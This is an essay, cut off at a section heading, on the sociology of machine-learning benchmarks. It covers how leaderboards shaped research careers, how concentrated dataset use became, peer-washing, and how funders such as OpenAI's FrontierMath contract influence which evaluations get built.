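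Koch and Peterson report that papers eventually needed a state-of-the-art result, rather than theoretical novelty, to get into leading machine learning venues, although such a result wasn't enough by itself. This was the most important change for reputation, because publications bring jobs and grants. But Koch and Peterson rely on people's accounts of the change and don't compare acceptance rates for papers with and without record scores, so we don't know how strong the requirement was or exactly when it took hold.

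The Netflix Prize showed how many people would compete for a place on a leaderboard. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released 100 million ratings by about 480,000 customers and held others back for testing. According to Orr and Kang, about 40,000 teams entered, including professors, students and hobbyists.

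That averages $25 in prize money per team, so the money can't explain why most of them took part. The public ranking may have attracted them, and competitors recalled eagerly refreshing it in the final hours. The data may have attracted them too, because few people outside large companies had ever worked with so much. Curiosity and enjoyment probably also played a part.

In 2009 a team led by researchers from AT&T reached the 10% target by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize but never used the winning system, because the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering work. The company had also moved into streaming, and could now see what people watched instead of relying on their ratings. The winners earned recognition for solving a task that had become less important in the three years since Netflix set it.

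### ImageNet 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 its creators ran an annual contest in which programs had to identify what the pictures showed. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's.

Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's design was close to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. AlexNet was much bigger, with 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to LeNet's 10,000. Its builders could train a network that large because they used graphics processors, chips made for video games that can do many calculations at once, and because ImageNet supplied over a million labelled pictures. Research on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, took off the following year.

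The ImageNet contest also changed what researchers expected of a good method. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) argues that it led researchers to test models with plenty of data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. Other methods can do better when data is scarce. Once many researchers had committed to deep learning, companies built software and chips for it, which made it even easier to use. Researchers who preferred other methods then had worse tools and faced tests that favoured deep learning.

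### Why accuracy pushed out other values

Koch and Peterson base their larger argument on a distinction between organic and formal evaluation. In organic evaluation, colleagues review a paper and then spend years using, criticising or ignoring it. They weigh many qualities, such as novelty, simplicity, cost and how well the work explains something, and no single authority decides the verdict. Formal evaluation needs a central authority, or at least a common standard, that fixes one or a few values in advance and measures them the same way for everyone. It is faster, and outsiders such as funders can understand the result. But whoever sets the standard takes over some of the field's power to decide what counts as good work.

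Accuracy became the main measure of a method's worth because funders could easily understand it and researchers could agree on it without agreeing on a theory of intelligence. Other qualities still mattered in the 1990s and 2000s. Papers often included learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so a method could earn credit for learning from little data. One mathematical theory of learning favoured methods that could learn with reasonable amounts of data and computation, and another favoured simpler models. Several families of methods had comparable accuracy, and each had supporters.

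Large neural networks upset this balance. They were more accurate than other methods, but they were expensive and hard to explain, and theory offered few guarantees about how they would behave. They also often became more accurate as researchers made them bigger, which went against the usual preference for simplicity. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an award speech at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to compare deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, who had built LeNet, replied that rejecting working methods because they lack a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light instead of where you lost them.

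*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a revised version of Koch and Peterson's paper, calls the relationship between benchmarking and deep learning a symbiosis. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Because the networks were so opaque, other researchers found it harder to judge them by anything except benchmarks. This account gives deep learning a larger causal role than the paper's 2024 title, which said benchmarking "set the stage" for it.

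The argument about careers is that if a paper needs a record score, the safest way to get one is to slightly improve the current best method. Someone who starts from an unfamiliar method may work for years and have nothing to publish.

Researchers can earn credit on a leaderboard each time they beat the record, which helps explain why competition for credit didn't spread them across different methods as Kitcher's model predicts. His model has a single prize. With repeated chances to earn credit, many groups can work on the same method and take turns setting records, so they have less incentive to leave it.

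Companies had their own reasons to stay with deep learning, including business risk. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power at least guarantees some improvement, while a conceptual breakthrough is unpredictable. That concern would apply even if nobody at the company cared about academic recognition.

### What the evidence can support

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including DARPA and NIST staff who had introduced the contests. They read archives, old editorials and recorded talks. They also searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords related to five approaches to AI. From this they estimated how fast papers on each approach were appearing. The rate for deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

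The interviews are good evidence of what DARPA intended but weaker evidence of why thousands of researchers changed direction. Many leaders of early AI had died, so the interviews were with people who had trained in their departments. The publication data begins six years after the first speech contest, so it can't show what changed when benchmarking arrived. Paper counts also don't reveal motives. Researchers could have moved to deep learning because it won them recognition, solved their problems or was now supported by everyone else's tools.

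### Whitley's scheme applied to the history

Both of Whitley's conditions, mutual dependence and task uncertainty, seem to have changed over this history. Koch and Peterson don't use his scheme, and he published it before the DARPA contests began. The ratings below are therefore an interpretation of their history and aren't based on measurements.

| Period | Functional dependence | Strategic dependence | Technical uncertainty | Strategic uncertainty | Whitley's matching example |
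|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before benchmarking, 1956 to mid-1980s | low | low | high | high | Management studies |
| Benchmarking with many methods, 1987–2011 | high | low | low | high | Artificial intelligence |
| Deep learning, 2012–2021 | high | high | low | low | Physics after 1945 |

Early on, rival camps of researchers could ignore one another's results, and their leaders had funding that didn't depend on persuading the other camps. Once groups shared datasets, a new score was meaningful only in comparison with earlier ones, so the significance of each group's results depended on everyone else's. Groups could still choose among many tasks and sponsors. After 2012, the most admired work needed huge datasets and computers that few organisations owned, so researchers had more reason to care what those organisations considered important.

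These ratings may fit the history so neatly because anyone who assigns them today knows how the field developed. In 1984, Whitley himself gave AI the ratings in the middle row, but Koch and Peterson's account would put the AI of that time in the top row. Either Whitley overestimated how much AI researchers relied on each other's techniques, or Koch and Peterson make the early field sound more divided than it was.

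His prediction that researchers would standardise their methods as functional dependence rose was only partly right. They standardised their tests, but several families of methods coexisted for about 25 years. His prediction that groups gather around fewer problems when strategic uncertainty falls remains untested here, because Koch and Peterson counted papers by method, not by problem. Technical uncertainty after 2012 was "low" only in the sense that researchers could see whose system had scored higher, though they often couldn't say why.

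### Is AI really a monoculture?

Koch and Peterson call the outcome a monoculture, like a farm that grows one very productive crop. Benchmarking alone didn't produce it, since the field stayed varied through those 25 years of benchmarking. It also took large datasets and graphics processors, as Koch and Peterson agree. Whether benchmarks were necessary is less clear. Speech recognition that works has obvious buyers, and companies might have adopted deep learning just as eagerly without leaderboards. To separate these causes, we would need a similar field that got the same technology without the contests, and nobody has found one.

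The label also depends on how finely we divide the field. The number of papers on older approaches didn't fall after 2013, but their share shrank because everything else grew. "Deep learning" also covers varied work, including new ways to generate images and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A keyword search that puts all of this in one category will find less variety than one that separates it.

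There is some independent evidence that AI research has narrowed. One analysis of 110,000 AI papers found that the diversity of their topics had stopped growing, and that work involving companies was less diverse than academic work. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) cites this analysis in its case against benchmark culture, but concedes that computing costs, industrial organisation and agreement on methods that work all contributed. The evidence therefore supports a loss of relative variety after 2012, and researchers' need for record scores is a plausible but unproven cause.

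### Did the contests identify better methods?

The recognition that came with benchmark rankings would be hard to defend if the rankings were arbitrary. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that they weren't. He accepts most of the usual complaints, including that researchers broke the statistical rules by reusing the same public test data thousands of times, and then asks why the field made progress anyway.

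He answers that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores don't. Popular models rank in much the same order on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web images, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. A group that topped ImageNet had therefore found something that also worked elsewhere.

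The best reply to the ImageNot experiment draws on Dotan and Milli's argument that plentiful data favours deep learning. ImageNot is as large as ImageNet, so the experiment gives strong evidence that the ImageNet contest ranked designs correctly when data is plentiful. It gives much less evidence about methods meant for small datasets, or about whether accuracy deserved so much weight.

Hardt is less confident about language models. Their developers train them on different and often undisclosed data, so a weaker model may score higher because its training data included more material like the test. Many benchmarks now also combine a large number of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers highlight now serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation.

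Campolo instead credits benchmarks with letting people who disagree work together. He draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who found that experts tend to adopt numerical rules when outsiders distrust them, as Pierce distrusted speech researchers. Once researchers accept a benchmark, they can set aside their theoretical disagreements and compete on the score. Researchers then come to enjoy working under a rule that funders had imposed, because it gives them quick feedback.

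Benchmark scores don't settle every dispute. LeCun and his critics all knew that deep learning had the best scores, but they disagreed about whether those scores amounted to scientific progress. Researchers can also argue about the test itself, as OpenAI and ARC Prize did over the harness for ARC-AGI-3. Campolo offers his account as a hypothesis, and admits that scores can't explain why a community accepted a particular benchmark in the first place.

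### Other ways to earn recognition

Critics disagree about whether to fix benchmark competition or make it less important. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) proposes a unified benchmarking system with fresh tests and strict quality control. Researchers would still earn recognition through scores, but it would be harder to raise those scores with leaked test data or tricks.

Lotfi and colleagues want researchers to be able to build careers without benchmark scores. They worry about ideas that turn out to be useful for something their inventors never had in mind. Support vector machines, a statistical method, looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, and most researchers favored them as a result. The few who kept working on neural networks preserved what later became deep learning. A new approach also has to compete with methods that others have spent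 years tuning, so it may look worse than it is.

They propose that conferences rank papers in several ways, for example by novelty and by benchmark performance, and accept the best from each list. They would also choose at random between papers of nearly equal quality, and give unfashionable work protected venues and long-term funding.

They raise the obvious objection themselves, which is that nobody can observe the ideas that were abandoned because of benchmarks. All their examples are of ideas that survived. They reply that conservationists protect species without knowing which ones will prove useful. That is a fair reason to want variety, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy or money to give up for it. One of their own cases is also evidence against their argument. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, did not claim to beat existing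 methods. A reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, yet the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. If Whitley is right about how reputations work, a new prize for novelty will change what researchers do only if the people who hire them respect the prize.

*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes giving researchers credit for explaining how models behave. A researcher would state an idea, work out a visible pattern it should produce in real models, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. One hypothetical example is the idea that language models stick more closely to a topic when the prompt is longer. If so, the similarity between prompt and answer should generally rise as prompts grow from 10 to 200 tokens (words or parts of words), but not in an older kind of network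 that lacks the mechanism supposed to cause the rise. A small university group could afford this test, and the results would be informative even if every model tested were out of date.

Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges that people who design their own tests can shape them, perhaps without noticing, to confirm what they already believe. He thinks clear predictions and comparison cases like the older network can make such experiments as rigorous as benchmarks. Those would help, but Bledsoe and Browning had also tested their method on data they chose themselves, and other people learned how poorly it could do only when Highleyman and Kamentsky ran it on their own data. Research built around ideas would need colleagues willing to do the same kind of checking, and they would get little credit for it under the priority rule.

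## Why do academic groups pick the benchmarks they pick?

An academic group chooses its benchmarks while planning its experiments, usually with reviewers in mind. Reviewers are researchers in the same field who advise a conference or journal on whether to accept a paper. If the group uses a familiar benchmark, they can compare its result with earlier ones and see that the group is competing with researchers the reviewers respect. Several studies have counted which benchmarks researchers use, but there is much less evidence about which of these two reasons matters more.

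### From the first experiment to the reviews

Suppose a doctoral student has a new method for recognising crops in satellite images. She could test it on EuroSAT, a well-known set of labelled satellite images, or on an obscure set that covers the crops she cares about. EuroSAT is less work because other papers have published scores on it, which she can copy into her results table. If she uses the obscure set, she has to run the rival methods herself and tune them carefully, since almost any new method looks good next to a badly tuned rival.

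An academic researcher needs a state-of-the-art result on a benchmark that reviewers recognise. She could easily set a record on one nobody else has used, but it wouldn't impress reviewers.

A researcher who uses EuroSAT, a well-known satellite image dataset, can justify the choice with one citation. If she uses an obscure dataset, she has to explain where the images came from, who labelled them and why they suit the problem, and reviewers may still suspect that she chose it because her method does well on it. In AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch, the sociologist who later wrote the history of benchmarking with Peterson, says he thinks some researchers know of a more suitable dataset but use a widely recognised one because their paper needs legitimacy. Others never hear of the better dataset because nobody is using it.

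Little direct evidence exists about what reviewers ask for. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. Three worked on natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), two on human-computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another field. All three language researchers said that reviewers expect comparisons with state-of-the-art models, and one called this "a tradition". None of the other five reported this pressure. In human-computer interaction, reviewers accept papers that use older models, while privacy researchers earn approval with formal guarantees, such as a proof that limits how much private information can leak.

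One researcher said reviewers sometimes asked why a group hadn't used larger models, which a university couldn't afford to run. A language researcher responded to the competition by looking for small areas where the leading models do badly. Kitcher's model predicts this kind of move away from a crowded problem.

Seven of the eight researchers relied mainly on colleagues' advice, and five had barely heard of leaderboards. Both findings are about choosing a language model for a project, so we can't use them to explain how people choose benchmarks. But they show that a researcher can follow the field's opinion without looking at a ranking.

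Eight interviews can show that some researchers feel this pressure, but not how common it is. If half of all language researchers felt it, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three picked at random would all report it. The three in this study weren't picked at random, because Sadeghi and colleagues recruited people through their own department at the University of Waterloo in Canada and through participants' contacts. They interviewed six students and two postdoctoral researchers, but no professors, and a single researcher did all the interviewing and analysis.

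The participants also described what they believed reviewers wanted, which may differ from what reviewers reward. Some conferences publish their reviews, so someone could count how often reviewers ask for a familiar benchmark and check whether papers without one do worse. Sadeghi and colleagues didn't attempt this. *A quest through interconnected datasets* (2024) makes a similar complaint about audio research, saying that reviewers look for better predictions and that papers questioning the underlying data have a harder time, but it doesn't count reviews either.

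### How concentrated are the choices?

The largest count is in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). It uses data from Papers With Code, a website run by Facebook's AI researchers, where volunteers and software recorded the datasets each paper used. The main analysis covered 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets. Koch and colleagues sorted the papers into 133 tasks, such as face recognition, and measured how unevenly each task's papers were spread over the available datasets.

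Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is the average difference in use between two datasets, divided by twice the average use. It is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose researchers working on a task have used five datasets 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 times. The average difference between two of these datasets is 25 uses, and the average use is 20, so the coefficient is 25/40, or about 0.63.

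In 2020, dataset use in the median task was almost as uneven as in this example, with a coefficient of 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after allowing for the size and age of each task. Researchers were concentrating on fewer datasets, though the trend was weaker in language processing.

The study also looked at where the datasets came from, counting a dataset as borrowed if its makers designed it for a different task. The table gives the figures for the median task in each group. "Methodology" covers general techniques, such as adapting a model trained on one kind of data to another.

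| Group of tasks | Share of dataset use that was borrowed | Share of datasets made for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

In the typical task, researchers had made most of the datasets themselves, but their papers more often used borrowed ones. Image generation was an extreme case, with only 7.49% of papers using a dataset made for that purpose. Borrowing can be reasonable, because photographs collected for one purpose can work well for another. Koch and colleagues treat it as a risk and don't claim that borrowing led to wrong results.

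In their interviews, Sadeghi and colleagues found pressure to match the state of the art only among language researchers. Yet Koch and colleagues found that language processing borrowed datasets less than other fields and was concentrating on a few of them more slowly. Both findings can be right, since reviewers may insist on a comparison with the best model without caring much which dataset is used. Koch and colleagues' counts also end in 2020, before ChatGPT, and Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed no computer vision researchers.

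Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of all recorded use. This figure leaves out the popular CIFAR image sets, because the database that Koch and colleagues used to trace institutions lacked the dissertation that introduced them. With CIFAR included, seven institutions would account for more than half. Koch told AIhub that most of the twelve owed their position to only one or two datasets. Their dominance therefore largely reflects the concentration on a few datasets, and is weak evidence that researchers prefer tests from famous institutions.

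These counts also mix testing with training, because a paper counted as using a dataset if it mentioned its name several times. Koch and colleagues removed datasets that only their makers had used, which hides the least successful ones.

Newer counts cover narrower fields. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) examines 73 papers on SMOTE and its descendants. SMOTE creates artificial examples of a rare category so that a program can learn to recognise it. The papers used 775 datasets, of which 552 appeared in only one paper. Grouping versions from the same source gives 491 families, 41 of which account for half of all use. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a similar mix of a few popular datasets and many rarely used ones in research on software that suggests films or products.

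Benchmark choice is more scattered in research on satellite images. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, reviewed 152 papers about general-purpose models trained on such images. The papers used 401 benchmarks, and the three most popular, including EuroSAT, accounted for only 10.6% of evaluations. About 35% of papers used none of the ten most popular benchmarks, so skipping EuroSAT is common. The number of benchmarks that appeared in just one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

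The Gini coefficient for this field was 0.51, but that can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.60, because Corley and colleagues kept the benchmarks that only one paper had used. Their study still shows that a field can publish for years without agreeing on a common set of tests.

### When use stands in for checking

Once many papers have used a benchmark, authors can cite those papers instead of asking whether it suits their purpose, a practice Eriksson and colleagues call peer-washing. Each author assumes that someone earlier did the checking, and each new paper makes that assumption look safer, even though sometimes nobody checked. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that most influential benchmarks were released as preprints without peer review, and another analysis in which only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing their results.

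The original choice of a benchmark can be arbitrary. Lena, a standard test image in computer vision, was part of a centrefold from the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*. Later researchers used it because earlier ones had. According to the most credible account, the first researchers to use it needed a picture, and somebody happened to walk in with the magazine.

Repeated use of a benchmark can also leave a serious flaw undiscovered. Eriksson and colleagues describe a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs accurately in X-rays but had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Without the X-rays that showed drains, its performance dropped by more than 20%. More papers reporting high scores on the original X-rays would have made the test look better established without revealing this flaw.

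Peer-washing helps cause path dependence, in which early choices limit later ones even after the original reasons no longer apply. Eriksson and colleagues describe how this can begin. A group releases a model and a benchmark together, perhaps choosing the benchmark for convenience, and the model becomes popular. Later groups then need scores on the same benchmark to compare their own models with the popular one. Published scores accumulate for that benchmark, while a new and possibly better one has none.

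New benchmarks can repeat the choices made in older ones. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 38.2% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or from exams written for people. Reusing questions saves work, but developers have less control over what the benchmark measures, and models are more likely to have seen the questions in training.

Path dependence can occur even if nobody cares about reputation, because groups that only wanted comparable numbers would still keep using the test with the most earlier scores. Peer-washing also involves the belief, which may be false, that such a popular test must be sound.

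A benchmark's popularity can also decline. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) tracked papers from 22 conferences and found that use of ImageNet peaked in 2022. Use of three language-model tests has risen sharply since 2023: MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MATH and GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems. This shift seems to have happened more because many researchers moved from pictures to language models than because they rejected ImageNet.

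Heavy use also has a benefit, because it gives critics a reason to examine a benchmark. Few people would look for flaws in a dataset that appears in only one paper. Koch and colleagues accept that a field needs to concentrate on a benchmark to some degree before it can establish, or dispute, what the benchmark measures.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify every benchmark and metric, and says that use in earlier papers isn't a sufficient reason for choosing a metric. It also recommends reporting established metrics so that readers can compare studies. A group can follow both recommendations by adding a better-suited measure to the usual one, though this takes extra work. The practice will become common only if reviewers start to ask researchers to justify their choices.

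### Building a benchmark for credit

A group can also earn credit by creating a benchmark that others use. Researchers used to consider this a poor career choice because machine learning gave more prestige to new models than to work on data. In the neighbouring field of software engineering, *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) found that dataset papers at one conference received fewer citations each than the other papers there.

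NeurIPS introduced a datasets and benchmarks track in 2021 so that papers on these subjects could compete with one another for acceptance. Koch and colleagues published their study there and won a best paper award. They welcomed the track but doubted it would lead the field to use a wider range of datasets, because researchers were already making datasets that others ignored.

The share of conference papers that present benchmarks has grown, and grew faster after 2022. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) identified 14,767 preprints that introduced or substantially updated a test for language models. Some describe versions of the same benchmark, so the number of separate benchmarks is smaller. New rewards may have encouraged this growth, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also gave researchers a new kind of system to test, and nobody has separated the two effects.

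Benchmark papers now seem to get about as much academic attention as other papers, at least in language model safety. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 safety benchmarks with 382 other papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination (made-up answers). It found no clear difference in citation rates, though the benchmarks' code collected more stars, a kind of public bookmark, on GitHub. Both groups of papers came from curated lists, so the comparison was with fairly visible work.

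Large benchmarks can also reward contributors with authorship. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tasks released in 2022, offered co-authorship to people whose tasks it accepted, and its paper lists about 450 authors. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions released in 2025, made a similar offer to people who wrote accepted questions. Experts can add a publication to their CV by writing a few good questions, and the organisers get material that would be expensive to commission. Humanity's Last Exam also offered cash prizes, so we can't tell how many people would have contributed for authorship alone.

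The rules for earning authorship affect what a benchmark contains. Humanity's Last Exam screened questions by checking whether leading models failed them. Contributors seeking authorship therefore had a reason to look for questions that confused the models of the time, whether or not those questions mattered in their own fields.

Authorship might also help a benchmark spread, since hundreds of contributors have a reason to mention it and to run it on their next model. None of the studies described here checks this by comparing how often contributors and similar non-contributors later used the benchmark.

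Recognition may matter less to people outside AI. In *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) propose a website for Latin American benchmarks that would reward contributors with public credit. They want doctors, lawyers and farming experts to take part because these experts know what a correct answer looks like, even though they usually can't program a test. The proposal comes largely from a company that wants the site to succeed, and it includes no evidence that public credit motivates contributors. By Whitley's reasoning, credit should motivate a university researcher up for promotion more than a doctor at a busy clinic.

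Most new benchmarks never become standard. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 3,765 benchmarks in which only a small minority were widely adopted. Even winning a prize may not help, since *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers on education data and found that one prize-winning dataset appeared in only one of them.

A researcher gets some credit when a conference accepts a benchmark paper, whether or not anyone later runs the benchmark, so a conference can make benchmark building more rewarding and still get few benchmarks that people use. Low adoption isn't always waste, though, because some benchmarks answer a narrow question once, and most scientific papers of any kind attract few readers, as Merton's figures on psychology suggested.

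Researchers don't know much about why a few benchmarks become dominant. *About Face* (2021) surveyed face recognition datasets with at least 74,211 citations between them and concluded that the reasons were uncertain, though it suggests that quality and being first both help. Labeled Faces in the Wild, for example, was the first face recognition benchmark to use web photographs of people in natural settings, and researchers kept using it for years.

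### Comparability, cost and merit

Comparability, cost and merit could each explain a group's choice of benchmark as well as reputation could, but each should produce some evidence that the others don't.

A group that wants comparable results has more reason to care how earlier groups ran a benchmark than one that mainly wants a familiar name in its results table. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, apparently using the same procedure. The results differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points in half of these cases, but by at least 5 points in 47 of them. On a set of images of cashew plantations, the model CROMA scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another.

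The close matches seem to favour comparability, but some authors may have copied a published number instead of running the model again, and a copied number will match however carelessly the original test was run. Corley and colleagues want authors to label each figure as copied or rerun, which would help settle this. Safety benchmarks have a related problem, because groups that each make their own repairs to the code may end up running slightly different tests under the same name. Chu and colleagues could run only 39% of their 31 benchmarks without changing the code.

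Whitley's distinction between functional and strategic dependence suggested also checking whether groups keep reporting a benchmark after leading researchers lose respect for it. None of these studies followed a benchmark through such a change. The decline of ImageNet can't serve as a test because so much of the field changed subject at the same time.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the satellite papers that used none of the ten most popular benchmarks, since using other benchmarks meant giving up easy comparison and familiar names. Some groups may have needed unusual tests because satellites carry different sensors. Others may have chosen tests on which their method did well, which is another way to seek recognition. If reputation can explain both why groups use the same benchmark and why they spread across hundreds, it has the same weakness as Bourdieu's theory, which fitted every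 choice a scientist could make.

The explanation can be tested by predicting beforehand that groups will pick familiar tests where reviewers insist on them and flattering tests where reviewers don't. Where reviewers don't insist, new methods should win by more on rare benchmarks than on common ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reports something close to this. Across 282 comparisons in eleven papers, a new method's chance of beating the original SMOTE didn't depend noticeably on the family of data used, but its margin did. Authors could therefore make an improvement look larger by choosing certain data, though the figures don't show that any of them did so on purpose.

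Ease of use matters for some choices. Half of the dataset entries with a stated size in the SMOTE papers had 800 or fewer examples, and half had nine or fewer measurements per example, so an ordinary computer can handle them easily. One small dataset, ecoli, appeared in 29 papers, while no dataset always listed with at least 10,000 examples appeared in more than nine. Chu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with working code had higher citation rates than those without accessible code. Even the working ones took the study's testers about two hours on average to set up and run.

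But a small old dataset is usually also a familiar one, so these counts can't show whether researchers choose it because it is easy to run or because they are used to it. As Koch and colleagues point out, few institutions supply large datasets because making them is expensive. That doesn't explain why researchers ignore datasets that their own colleagues have already made and released. A better test would track the use of a respected benchmark that was hard to run. If its use jumped after someone published convenient software for it, difficulty had been the obstacle. None of these studies includes such a test.

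Merit is the hardest rival explanation to test, because there is no agreed measure of a benchmark's quality. If groups chose on merit, they would adopt better tests regardless of who made them, and would switch after someone exposed a serious flaw. Researchers do say they choose on merit. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* reports a survey in which authors named data quality, ease of use and freshness as the most valuable features of a dataset. But Latour and Woolgar's interviewees also left credit out when they explained their choices, so such answers may reflect how scientists like to see themselves more than how they choose.

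Chu and colleagues compared merit and reputation more directly. They ranked the 31 safety benchmarks by citations per day and by the highest h-index among each benchmark's authors. The h-index, their measure of prominence, is the largest number *h* for which an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.71, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. Citations had no significant correlation with code quality, as scored by automatic checking software.

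This supports Merton's idea that people pay more attention to work by those who are already famous. The finding isn't circular, since a successful benchmark can raise its author's h-index by at most one. But famous researchers may also have better ideas, and Chu and colleagues say they can't separate these causes. Tidy code is a poor measure of merit, because a neatly written benchmark can still contain useless questions. Citations don't reliably measure use either, since authors often cite benchmarks they haven't run.

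The table in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) also measures merit by how well a test separates models. SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, scored 0.998 and had three recorded uses. SWE-Bench, the older relative of SWE-Bench Pro, scored 0.609 and had 57. SWE-Bench had a head start, but Humanity's Last Exam, which was about as new as SWE-Lancer, scored 0.661 and had 56 uses. The ability to separate models didn't decide which tests became popular. However, that ability is only one part of merit, and the table doesn't distinguish academic users from commercial ones.

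Merit also depends on the user. Researchers have used criminal justice data to test methods for making algorithms fairer. Eriksson and colleagues cite the objection that a paper like this can be excellent research on methods but irrelevant or harmful to a court. Other methods researchers will cite the paper anyway, and those citations could mislead a court that took them as approval.

An experiment could separate these motives better than more counting. Researchers could write two versions of the same paper, one using a familiar benchmark and the other an obscure one that independent experts had judged equally good, and send them to different reviewers. They could also tell some reviewers that a famous group built the obscure benchmark and tell others that an unknown group did, to see how much the builder's name matters. If both versions included full comparison scores and reviewers still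 preferred the familiar benchmark, comparability, cost and merit would be poor explanations for that preference.

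## How do funders influence which evaluations get built?

A group can have a good idea for a test that colleagues would admire and still lack the money to build it. Someone has to pay people to write the tasks, and pay again whenever a new model needs testing. The funder's influence depends partly on the form of the funding.

A government can fund contestants, as DARPA did, or employ its own testers, as Britain does at the AI Security Institute. A charity can choose a topic and invite applicants to propose their own tests, as Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, did for AI agents. Prizes, such as those the Center for AI Safety offered for safety benchmarks in its SafeBench competition, usually come after most of the work is done, so they suit groups that could afford the work without them. A lab can commission a benchmark under contract and ask to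 own the result. Labs can also give evaluators computing time or early access to a model, which would be expensive or impossible to buy.

Epoch AI has built FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and its successors with money from a private patron, a lab contract and charitable grants, and with free computing time. The builder and the subject stayed the same, so it is easier to see what each kind of support changed.

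### The FrontierMath contract

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI then approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems on these terms:

- OpenAI owns the problems. It can see all of them and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI keeps back for independent testing (the holdout set).
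- Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI can't show the problems or solutions to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to say publicly that OpenAI was involved.

The statement doesn't give a price. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, used Epoch AI's job adverts to guess that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The commenter assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times the number OpenAI commissioned, so the guess is probably too high.

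Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. It had already asked to name OpenAI as the funder, but OpenAI gave permission only shortly before 20 December, when it unveiled its o3 model. OpenAI said o3 had scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. Also on 20 December, a new version of the benchmark's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. The four earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI, and the new one didn't say that OpenAI had the problems.

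The LessWrong post, by a contractor on the project, made the arrangement widely known in January 2025. To prevent leaks, Epoch AI had told the mathematicians writing the problems to keep them out of email and shared online editors. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* also reports that most contributors seem to have believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. They took these precautions without knowing that an AI company already had most of the answers.

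Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing who the funder was or what data it could see. But Epoch AI later said it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Besiroglu admitted that it had told only some of them. OpenAI's terms therefore don't explain why many contributors didn't know that a lab was involved.

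### What OpenAI could do with the problems

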